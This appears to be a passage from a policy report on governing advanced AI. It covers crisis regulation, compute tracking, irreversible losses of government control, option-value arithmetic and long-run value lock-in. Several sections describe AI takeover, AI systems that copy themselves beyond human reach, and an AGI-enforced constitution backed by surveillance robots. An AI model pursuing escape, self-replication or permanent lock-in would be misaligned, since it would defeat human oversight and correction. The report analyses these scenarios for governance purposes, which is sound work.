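- Rival governments would keep private channels open and practise their responses together.

Drafting rules in advance has worked before. The chemicals that replaced CFCs spared the ozone layer but turned out to warm the climate. Negotiators drafted a text to phase them down years before governments adopted it in 2016.

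Almost any outcome fits the argument, which is a weakness. The July attack on Hugging Face led to a voluntary accord and a US–China warning channel, but no binding global rules. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that the attack harmed too few countries to count as the right kind of crisis, and they might be correct. But a government could wait a long time for a crisis that meets every condition, and the AT&T case shows that patient litigation can sometimes bring an industry under new rules without one, at least within a single country.

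Another objection is that people write crisis rules in a hurry. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and kept renewing some of its surveillance powers long after they were due to expire. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that, after the Enron scandal, Congress had adopted corporate-governance rules despite little research evidence that they would work. One remedy is to make laws expire unless legislators renew them, though renewal can easily become routine, as it did with the Patriot Act.

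Crisis rules can also protect incumbents. The banking reforms of 1933 limited the interest that banks could pay depositors, which spared banks from competing with one another on rates. The last limits on savings accounts ended in 1986. DuPont gained a market for its CFC substitutes when CFCs were restricted. Poorer countries had little influence over the financial rules written after 2008. In an AI emergency, the company that built the failing system might be the only one that understood it, and officials would be tempted to adopt whatever plan it offered. Drafting rules in advance reduces the haste, but it helps limit the industry's influence only if outsiders do much of the drafting.

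### Does AI move too fast for these precedents?

Nagar and Eaves cite research by METR in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months. If that had been happening during the second AT&T case, which took 109 months from suit to break-up, the tasks would have grown by a factor of

$$2^{109/7} \approx 49{,}000$$

That number is not a forecast, but a court that took nine years would be ruling on a different technology from the one in the complaint. Even in the 28 months between the discovery of the ozone hole and the treaty, there would be four doublings, a 16-fold increase. Later estimates, including one from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the doubling time nearer four months, which would make the increase 128-fold.

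This is a serious objection to copying the AT&T case, but delay and arguments over jurisdiction took up much of the nine years. Legislators can reduce both by deciding in advance which regulator or court has authority. Fast progress may also make harm visible sooner, which would both increase the need for a political response and speed it up.

How much speed matters depends on what a rule describes. The AT&T settlement required local companies to give every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price to those AT&T received. A judge could apply that requirement to equipment that hadn't been invented yet, but a threshold for computing power can go out of date within a few years. Rules about who may inspect a model, who pays for damage and who must prove safety should stay useful for longer, although inspectors would have to keep learning what to look for.

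The fastest response in these cases, the reactor shutdowns of 1979, came from an agency that already licensed every plant and employed people who understood the plants. The EU's AI Office can now restrict models but has few staff, and no American federal agency yet licenses frontier models the way the nuclear regulator licensed reactors.

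## Which means of governing AI could be lost for good, and is that a reason to act early?

A government that puts off regulating AI may lose some of its means of doing so. A trained AI model is a computer file, and once thousands of strangers have copied it, no court order can bring it back. Putting off the regulation of telephones mostly lost the American government time, because the exchanges were still where AT&T had built them when it sued the company in 1974. Officials also knew where to find the reactors they shut down in 1979.

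### Why governments watch the chips

Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to make AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips is hard to hide because it draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Whoever holds the chips can deny others access to them, and inspectors can count the chips and measure their speed. The supply also depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

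Algorithms and trained models are much harder to control than chips, because people can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to an encryption method called RSA. A chip can only be in one place, and while one person is using its computing power nobody else can.

A government that controls chips can see who is training large models, influence who gets to train them, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. American export controls already rely on this. But Sastry and colleagues warn that some small, specialised models may be dangerous despite needing little compute, and that better chips and algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips.

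### What a government could not get back

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still stop or slow AI development if they later decided that they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which has called for an international halt to advanced AI development. He tests the question against one particular plan, in which states would:

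- ban training runs above a certain amount of compute;
- move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory;
- restrict research that would let developers get round the limit;
- inspect one another to check that everyone complies.

People could keep using existing models. The plan is demanding, and Barnett accepts that his analysis matters less to governments that would be content with liability law or company safety reports.

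He finds fifteen developments that could make the plan unworkable or much more expensive, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods that need far less training compute; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an AI system that can run and copy itself without people |
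| Difficult | Chips too widely spread to track; chip-making spread across many producers; training split between many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; lack of deterrence |

The plan depends on training a model taking far more chips than running it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it once it is trained. Inspectors therefore need to watch only the large sites until somebody trains a dangerous model, after which they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

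Deleting the model would not solve the problem. Developers make many copies during training and save many intermediate versions, and a company could keep one. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett writes that even if a government destroyed every copy, it might be unable to prove this to a rival. If a developer published the model, or a thief leaked it, anyone with a few suitable chips could run it. A system that could also rent computers and copy itself would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude, but he notes that even these measures might fail because some data centres have shielding.

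How soon this matters depends on what counts as "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett includes models that could directly cause catastrophic harm, models that could substantially help to build such systems, and models that somebody could modify to do either. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, so a strict reader of this definition might say that developers have already built a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett thinks they could build one soon, but gives no year.

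The ratings are his own judgements, and some are debatable. He rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse in his table but writes elsewhere that it might be effectively irreversible. Chips, unlike published algorithms, wear out or become obsolete in about five or six years. Most of those that governments lose track of in 2026 would therefore be gone by the early 2030s, and the loss could be reversed if governments tracked the replacements. His rating of company influence as reversible looks optimistic, given how well the leading companies have kept their position while the rules changed.

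### How fast control over compute weakens

As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, it takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

years to fall tenfold. That is about 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold.

Researchers disagree widely about the real rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts it at roughly two- to sixfold a year. Barnett gives a range of three- to sixtyfold. Barnett's top figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures the yearly fall in the least training compute any model used to reach each score on a combined index of AI tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the literature and finds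 error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. It gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into one of about 2.5-fold. But half the weight in that estimate is on the falling cost of running models, so it is only a partial guide to training.

The table applies these rates to a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today, assuming the type of chip and the length of the training run stay the same.

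| Yearly fall | Source of the figure | Years until 10,000 chips are enough | Years until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3-fold | Low end of Barnett's range | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | Best guess at Epoch AI | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 0.6 | 1.7 |

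A law that covered only large data centres would miss a hundred chips, which would fit in an ordinary office building. Reaching that point would take under two years at the fastest rate or more than seven at the slowest.

The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely say how much compute they used, and researchers often have only a handful of models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of one common method can give an estimated improvement of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million times, in a single year. Some of the measured gain also comes from training a new model on an older model's answers, which works only if somebody has already paid to train the older one. Epoch AI describes an early example in which the new model kept 97% of the older one's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

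### Do new abilities still need the largest clusters?

These falling requirements apply to abilities that some model already has. Despite the savings, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of the company's yearly spending at fourfold. If new abilities keep appearing first in a few very large data centres, a government that monitors those sites can learn of a new danger before small groups can reproduce it.

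This gives the government time. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 100,000 chips to train. A group with 1,000 chips could match it once the requirement had fallen a hundredfold, which would take 4.2 years if it fell threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold and two years at tenfold. Governments could use that time to repair vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines, but they can't count on keeping the ability from others permanently.

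Small groups may benefit less from better algorithms than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. For a run of $10^{16}$ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed only about twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold reduction for algorithms in general. Most of the gain came from a new model design called the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both help large runs far more than small ones.

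However, a single H100 chip can perform $10^{16}$ operations in under a minute. A thousand of them running for four months could perform more than $10^{24}$, well into the range where the study's projected gains are large. Those projections are also extrapolated from experiments that used at most $10^{18}$ operations. The finding is therefore reassuring about hobbyists but provides little evidence about a well-funded company or a hostile state.

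Limits on large clusters might slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the training of bigger models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the biggest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Discovery could instead speed up if AI systems take over much of the research. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations of this scenario, software improvements keep accelerating without any more chips or researchers. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of it happening, because the data are too poor to support one.

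All this assumes that the small group has to train its own model. If a developer publishes one, the number of chips a user needs drops immediately from 100,000 to perhaps ten. If training requirements fell threefold a year, the same drop would take 8.4 years. Since the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading models, a dangerous ability would probably spread faster through publication. Monitoring large clusters delays that spread by years only if the developers who use them also keep their models private and secure against theft.

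### The trouble with waiting for proof

Barnett admits that governments may not recognise the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to test whether the model could start a dangerous line of AI development by itself. He concludes that governments should act before the evidence is clear.

That conclusion takes one side of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone can foresee its effects. David Collingridge gave the example of the motor car in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. If Parliament had designed the next century's road laws around that finding, it would have acted early but on the wrong problem.

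To deal with this, Collingridge wanted people to prefer decisions they could easily correct later. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had made a related argument about land development in 1974. Someone who dams a valley can't get the old one back, so there is a benefit to waiting that an ordinary comparison of costs leaves out. Economists call this benefit option value, the worth of being able to decide later with more information.

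Both waiting and acting early can destroy options. A government that waits may lose control of the technology, while one that restricts AI now may be stuck with a bad law, and its country may never get some of the benefits. Option value therefore doesn't automatically favour either choice, and the answer depends on how likely and how large each of these losses is.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, restricting AI causes a loss of 30 and prevents the danger completely, while the unrestrained danger causes a loss of 100. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real. If the government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real, but there is a 50% chance that by then it will have lost the ability to restrict AI.

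If it restricts AI now, it pays 30 whether or not the danger is real. If it waits, it pays nothing in the 80% of cases where there is no danger. In the other 20%, half the time it can still impose the restriction for 30, and half the time it suffers the full 100. The average cost is

$$0.2 \times (0.5 \times 30 + 0.5 \times 100) = 13$$

Now suppose the government can spend 3 on preparation, such as tracking chips and hiring experts, and that this cuts the chance of losing control from 50% to 10%. The average becomes

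$$3 + 0.2 \times (0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 100) = 10.4$$

| | Danger has a 20% chance | Danger has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 13 | 39 |
| Prepare, then decide | 10.4 | 25.2 |

If the probability of danger is 60%, waiting without preparing is the worst choice. Waiting becomes worse than restricting now once the probability passes about 46%. Preparing is the best of the three options when the probability is between about 11% and 73%, so two people who disagree quite strongly about the risk could still agree to prepare. Below 11%, preparing isn't worth its cost of 3, and above 73% the government should restrict AI immediately.

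The example favors preparation because it assumes that the government discovers the danger in time, but Barnett admits that the warning may never come. Suppose that half the time a real danger stays hidden until it is too late to act. If the chance of danger is 20%, the average loss is then 16.5 from waiting and 16.7 from preparing, so preparing is no longer worthwhile. If the chance is 60%, the average loss from preparing is 44.1, while the loss from restricting now is still only 30. If Barnett is right, a government has more reason to restrict AI early and less reason to build powers for later use, unless the preparation also makes it better at spotting danger.

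The best choice also depends on the size of the danger. If the harm would be 1,000 instead of 100, and the government does find out in time, the expected loss from waiting is 103 even at a probability of 20%. The expected loss from preparing is 28.4, barely less than from restricting now. If the harm would be above about 1,080, restricting now has the lower expected loss. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will therefore see preparation as too little, even if they agree with everybody else about the probability.

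### Two programmes for keeping options open

Barnett's proposals fall into five groups:

1. Governments would find out where AI chips are, act against smuggling and require new chips to report their location at all times. They would also limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing over the internet instead.
2. They would keep chip production concentrated by controlling exports of the machines that make chips.
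3. They would pay for research into devices that can tell whether a chip is training a model or only running one, and that a hostile state can't fool.
4. AI developers would have to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and employees who raised concerns would have legal protection. Permanent inspectors, like those at nuclear plants, are a further option.
5. The United States and China would begin sharing information, for instance on where their large data centres are. Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust.

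Barnett says that these measures would impose "relatively small costs today", but he gives no estimate. In the example, if the danger has a 20% chance of occurring, cutting the chance of losing control from 50% to 10% is worth at most 5.6, so a programme that cost 8 would not be worthwhile. Some of the burden would also fall on people with little say. A university that wanted its own chips might have to rent from Amazon or Google instead, and so might a poorer country trying to depend less on American companies.

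In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI propose a programme that interferes less with the market. They start from four assumptions: AI might within ten years transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did; nobody knows what form this would take; such a technology will need some government oversight; and building the institutions for that oversight takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly become capable of regulating well.

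Winter and Bullock's measures include reports to government, public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft and much more hiring. They argue that these would hardly burden companies. The reporting rule that Biden's officials proposed would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify the money.

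That argument is too broad because it would justify any plan with a 5% chance of helping, including plans that compete for the same few experts and the same parliamentary time. It supports a larger budget but doesn't help a minister decide how to spend it.

Winter and Bullock want regulators, who can act faster than legislators, to define which models a law covers. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in cost, but a fixed limit in a statute would still have been awkward to change. Winter and Bullock also oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws. Congress passed only 27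 bills that became law in 2023, so it would be unlikely to repeal such a ban or replace the lost state rules soon.

The two programmes protect against different losses. An expert agency might recognise a dangerous model early, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded. Winter and Bullock want better protection against theft, but their list includes no limit on developers deliberately publishing a model. Barnett's chip measures would preserve more physical control, but they would be of little use if officials didn't know when to exercise it.

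Each programme is worth more if the government also has the other. Suppose again that the danger has a 20% chance of being real and stays hidden half the time. Hiring experts who cut how often it stays hidden to one time in ten saves 2.8 on average if the chance of losing control is 50%, and 5.0 if the government has already reduced that chance to 10%.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause makes a law end on a set date unless legislators renew it. This appears to answer Collingridge's dilemma, because a government can act early and still drop the rule if it proves mistaken. In the example, suppose a temporary restriction costs 10 and keeps the government in control until it knows whether the danger is real. If it is, the government extends the restriction at a cost of another 20. The average cost is 14 if the chance of danger is 20%, and 22 if it is 60%. At 60%, this is better than preparing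 without a restriction.

The lower averages depend on legislators letting the law expire. If there is a 50% chance that they renew it even after the danger turns out to be imaginary, the averages rise to 22 and 26, and preparing has the lower average in both cases. Congress's repeated renewal of Patriot Act powers suggests this could easily happen.

A law can also expire when it is still needed. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse. A later Congress could restore the ban, but it would have to deal with all the weapons sold in the meantime. The same problem would arise with a temporary ban on publishing dangerous AI models. If the ban lapsed for one month and a developer published a model, renewing the ban would not undo the release. Sunset clauses suit duties that can lapse and be restored without lasting damage,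 such as reporting, much better than they suit controls on chips and model files.

Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules as another way to stay flexible. A legislature could decide now that certain restrictions will take effect if a model passes a specified test, such as one of its ability to help make a biological weapon. The restrictions would not apply before they are needed, and legislators would not have to write them in a panic. But someone has to choose the test, and Barnett thinks nobody yet knows how to set such thresholds reliably.

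### Who would control the new powers?

Powers that a government creates to keep its options open can also help it stay in power. This is why Winter and Bullock don't propose wider emergency powers. As an example, they cite the Department of War's use of measures meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to retaliate against Anthropic over a contract negotiation. A government might need those same measures in a real emergency. They suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

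They also argue that some kinds of capacity are hard to abuse, since it is difficult to see how a president could persecute opponents with an office that is very good at testing models. This seems right about the testing, but less so about the information that companies would have to hand over. Political supervision may not help much if the politicians are the ones abusing the agency. A reader commenting on a shorter version of the argument by Bullock (2026) pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June, after which the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An agency that a careful government staffs with experts could, a few years later, answer to a president who wants to use it against a particular company.

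Governments also change what they use a power for. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, early work on compute aimed to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, but around 2021 and 2022 American policy came to focus on slowing down China. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises a similar worry about international limits on AI, since many versions of them would concentrate power and centralize development. It still argues that people should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI, because having it doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

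This objection applies more strongly to Barnett's programme than to Winter and Bullock's. A system that can check whether chips are running only approved models gives a great deal of power to whoever approves the models. Concentrating chips in a few cloud companies makes them easier to track, but also strengthens some of the companies whose political influence Barnett lists among the threats to his plan.

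Sastry and colleagues propose several safeguards, including privacy protections, regular reviews of which chips need controlling, and exempting small-scale computing. That exemption would become harder to keep as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds each year, a government that began by monitoring clusters of 100,000 chips would have to monitor clusters of 1,000 after about four years to get the same protection. After about six years it would have to monitor clusters of 100, which would mean inspecting universities and medium-sized firms.

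## Could arrangements made around the arrival of advanced AI last for centuries?

A government that began by tracking large clusters of chips and ended up inspecting universities might be slow to give up those powers, but a few decades of overreach would be far from permanent. Wars, deaths, inventions and changes of mind have ended nearly every earlier regime. An arrangement could last for centuries only if something kept them from ending it too, and some philosophers and AI researchers think advanced AI could do so.

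### Do the effects of today's choices wash out?

A king who founded a town in 1300 affected the lives of people in 2026, but nobody in 1300 could have known whether the town would make 2026 better or worse. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, says that an action's effects have washed out once the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to how good things are from then on. If the effects of everything people do now wash out, early decisions about AI may matter for decades, but nobody could use them to improve the far future in a predictable and significant way.

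People who accept this often make an exception for human extinction, since nobody can undo it. MacAskill thinks the case for this exception is weaker than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is an over 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. That leaves roughly one chance in four that the region would stay empty, so preventing extinction mostly affects who lives there. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation too, run by machines. Anyone who calls that a lasting disaster is predicting that one civilisation would be worse than another in the very distant future, so they can't consistently say that such predictions about human governments are impossible. A sceptic who doubts all such predictions can accept this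 argument without changing their view.

To answer that sceptic, MacAskill has to find effects that show what he calls persistent path dependence. Such effects could easily have gone otherwise, last about as long as civilisation does, and predictably change the future's expected value. People disagree about whether institutions can have them. A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Surely “lock-in” implies stability and persistence?*, reads the philosopher Christian Tarsney as doubting that institutional reform is a true lock-in, and complains that he gives little argument for this. The case for lock-in was once thinly argued too. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, had argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”* he admitted that his case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no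 in-depth technical report behind it.

### A constitution that an AI enforces

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later wrote something close to that report, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). It defines lock-in as a significant fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. By this definition, a ruling group that will almost certainly never rewrite its constitution has locked it in, even if it could do so tomorrow. A locked-in feature may also keep changing. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might look very different in 300 years, but its victory could still make some long-run outcomes much more likely.

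Finnveden and colleagues assume an AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that lock-in would then be feasible, and say much less about how likely anyone is to attempt it. MacAskill retells their argument with a single dominant power, which could be a country, a company or an alliance, that wants to keep a constitution for ever. It would take four steps:

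1. It aligns an AGI to the constitution, which means training the system until it understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution. Police and military robots obey the text, and they watch for anyone building robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no fire or earthquake can destroy them all.
4. It regularly starts up the original version and uses it to check the AIs in service, which change as they learn.

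The last step has no equivalent in ordinary government. The people who write a constitution can't foresee every dispute, and later judges fill the gaps with their own views. MacAskill compares consulting the stored AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what they meant.

Keeping the information intact is the easy part. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, independently of the others, and engineers replace the bad copies every year. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 years. With five, it will be wrong about once in 100,000 years. The copies have to be far apart, because one meteor could destroy several stored together.

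Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that the AGI's goals would stay fixed while it learned. Humans seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions, which new experiences can shift. If AGI were similar, the institution could reset its systems often, or have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. It could also give the same facts to several fresh copies in different orders and compare their answers. If that failed, it could ban philosophy or stop technological change. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

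Enforcement would have been unaffordable in 2022. By their figures, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour that year. Assigning an AI watcher of that size to each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. They cite past falls in the price of computing of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years at the slower rate, the annual cost would be about $117 trillion, roughly the world's output. At the faster rate, it would be about $2.3 trillion, or about 2% of that output. They also think a dominant institution could manage with much less surveillance, perhaps only enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for space without permission.

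### What has ended regimes so far

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill's main essay on the subject for Forethought, describes seven mechanisms that could make such arrangements last, including an AI-enforced constitution. Four give people more control over the future, and three reduce disruption to their plans.

| What has brought change in the past | What could remove it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
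| Institutions rely on people with aims of their own | AGI that enforces the institution's rules | More control |
| Rulers grow old and die | Digital minds, or medicine that ends ageing | More control |
| Each generation thinks differently from the last | Choosing the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of children | More control |
| People change their own minds | Technology for fixing one's own beliefs and preferences | More control |
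| Inventions upset the balance of power | Technological maturity, when little is left to invent | Less disruption |
| Rivals compete | Power concentrated in very few hands | Less disruption |
| Armies conquer territory | Weapons and distances that make defence much easier than attack | Less disruption |

Rulers have had limited control over what happens after they die. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969, but Spain had a democratic constitution by 1978, three years after Franco's death. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could have trained an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of it, which would not have aged, could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army.

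Removing one cause of change may do little to prevent change if the others remain. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks leadership succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, because coups, wars and revolts would remove most of them anyway.

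The last row of the table matters most in space. Star systems are so far apart that a defender could probably see an attack coming years ahead, so whoever settled one first might keep it indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy. He adds that fixed borders alone would not amount to lock-in, because ideas can spread without anyone losing territory.

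All things considered, MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, with most of that fall coming from events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is his personal judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. If the expected variance falls by a third, a well-informed observer in 2100 might give one of the two outcomes a chance of about 79%. So even on MacAskill's view, a lot would remain open after this century.

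The mechanisms behind persistent path dependence explain how an arrangement could last, but often not whether people should want it to. For example, rulers who live for ever might become crueller or wiser. MacAskill's strongest example of an arrangement people should not want to last is dictatorship, because people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and nobody can make them respond to opposing arguments. For most other arrangements, someone in 2026 who knew that a choice would last for a thousand years might still not know which option to pick.

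### From ten years to for ever

A regime does not need all this technology when it takes power. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, and use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine added to their life expectancy faster than they aged.

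Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If $h(t)$ is the risk per unit of time after $t$ years, the chance of still being in power is

$$S(t) = e^{-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds}$$

An arrangement has a nonzero chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly risk of ending, summed over all future years, is finite. As MacAskill notes, that requires the yearly risk to fall faster than $1/t$, where $t$ is time in years.

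The table compares three regimes that each have a 10% chance of losing power in their first decade. The first never gets safer. The second follows the 10, 20, 40 pattern with a 10% risk in every stage. The third follows the same pattern but halves the risk with each new stage, to 5%, 2.5% and so on.

| Years in power | 10% risk every decade | 10% risk in each doubled stage | Risk halves in each doubled stage |
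|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 1,270 | about 1 in 650,000 | 48% | 81% |
| 10,230 | practically none | 35% | 81% |
| 10.5 million | practically none | 12% | 81% |

The middle regime will certainly fall eventually, because its yearly risk declines only as fast as $1/t$. But it has nearly an even chance of lasting a thousand years, which is long enough for the question here. Even if the last regime began with a 50% risk of falling in its first decade, it would have a 29% chance of never falling if that risk halved at every stage. How long a regime lasts depends mostly on whether each period in power makes the next one safer.

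Pierson argues that policies get harder to reverse as they age, which suggests that this sometimes happens. But the Soviet Communist Party lost power within a few years of starting to reform, despite 74 years of rule, a secret police and control of the schools. AT&T also spent decades strengthening its position before the courts split it up. MacAskill attributes such failures to the lack of AGI. Because no past institution had AGI, history can't confirm the later stages of his example.

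### Can arrangements from 2026 reach that far?

Most of the mechanisms need AGI or technology that MacAskill expects AGI to produce. A licensing rule or a data centre from 2026 can last for centuries through these mechanisms only if it first determines who holds power when AGI arrives, or which rules are in force then. Arguments for the strong claim about 2026 often omit this step.

The first stages of reaching escape velocity need no advanced technology, and MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach it. He suggests that even the framers of the American constitution may have done so. Their liberal values have survived in modified form for over 250 years. Those values could last much longer if the United States reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) first and builds them into AI-enforced institutions.

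The example shows that an early choice can matter greatly later, but it is weak evidence for a deadline. Americans had more than two centuries to change what the founders wrote, and they did change it, most importantly by abolishing slavery. If the founders' values are locked in, the decisive choice will be the one someone makes about the AGI. The founders could not have known that their text would matter in this way.

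An arrangement made in 2026 would have to last a much shorter time to still be in place when AGI arrives. Suppose that each year a typical AI rule has a 20% chance of being replaced, which is not pessimistic given the record so far, and the location of the main data centres has a 2% chance of changing.

| | Still in place in 2030 | Still in place in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| AI rule | 41% | 4% |
| Location of data centres | 92% | 75% |

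On these numbers, a rule written now would probably have long-run effects only if AGI came very soon. The American government's power over AI sites on its territory would have a good chance of lasting until 2040. The advantages of today's leading companies might last that long too, but their present management probably would not. If AGI arrived in 2028, control over it might depend on Anthropic's founders and trustees, OpenAI's board or officials in Washington, all of whom already have a role today. Whoever had control would still have to want to lock something in, and would have to keep rivals from interfering.

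*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) claims that values encoded in "2026-era governance systems" become fixed, so that by 2050 these systems would work against what people had since come to want. But developers replace their models within months, and governments have rewritten most AI rules within a year or two. For values from 2026 to survive until 2050, somebody would have to copy them into each new system. Developers sometimes train new models on older models' answers, which might carry some values over. But they also correct what they dislike in the older models, and nothing yet suggests that they will stop.

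MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass that people can still shape before it sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes that society is so malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that societies generally become harder to change over time. Any one of these doubts would weaken the case for urgency, even if AGI could in principle enforce a constitution for ever.

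### A takeover, or competition between values?

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the same book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He argued that MacAskill mixed up two very different ways values might stop changing. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any departure from them. In the other, no one is in charge, and competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common.

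Early choices are decisive if there is a takeover, because only the winner's values survive. Under competition they may hardly matter, since the same values could prevail from any starting point. For example, if societies that reinvest everything outgrow those that spend on leisure, most people or AIs will eventually live in societies that reinvest, regardless of the laws passed in 2026.

*AGI and Lock-in* contains a possible reply. Whatever their ultimate goals, AI systems might be equally good at earning, fighting and inventing. An AI that wanted more leisure for humans could postpone that leisure and reinvest as much as its rivals did. Nobody's values would then give them an advantage, and those with the most power at the start could keep it. Whether this is right is one of the main questions the debate depends on. The argument seems doubtful for values that require spending now, such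 as a commitment to feeding people who produce nothing.

Hanson also denied that immortality makes values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change their values, and software changes all the time although it never ages. The 2025 essay answers this better than the book did. Firms and cities depend on people who come and go with their own aims, and software changes largely because programmers change it. Neither cause of change would apply to an institution staffed by AGIs, with stored originals to check them against. But somebody would still have to take power first. Hanson thought that only a very sudden leap by one AI system could bring that about, and he considered such a leap unlikely.

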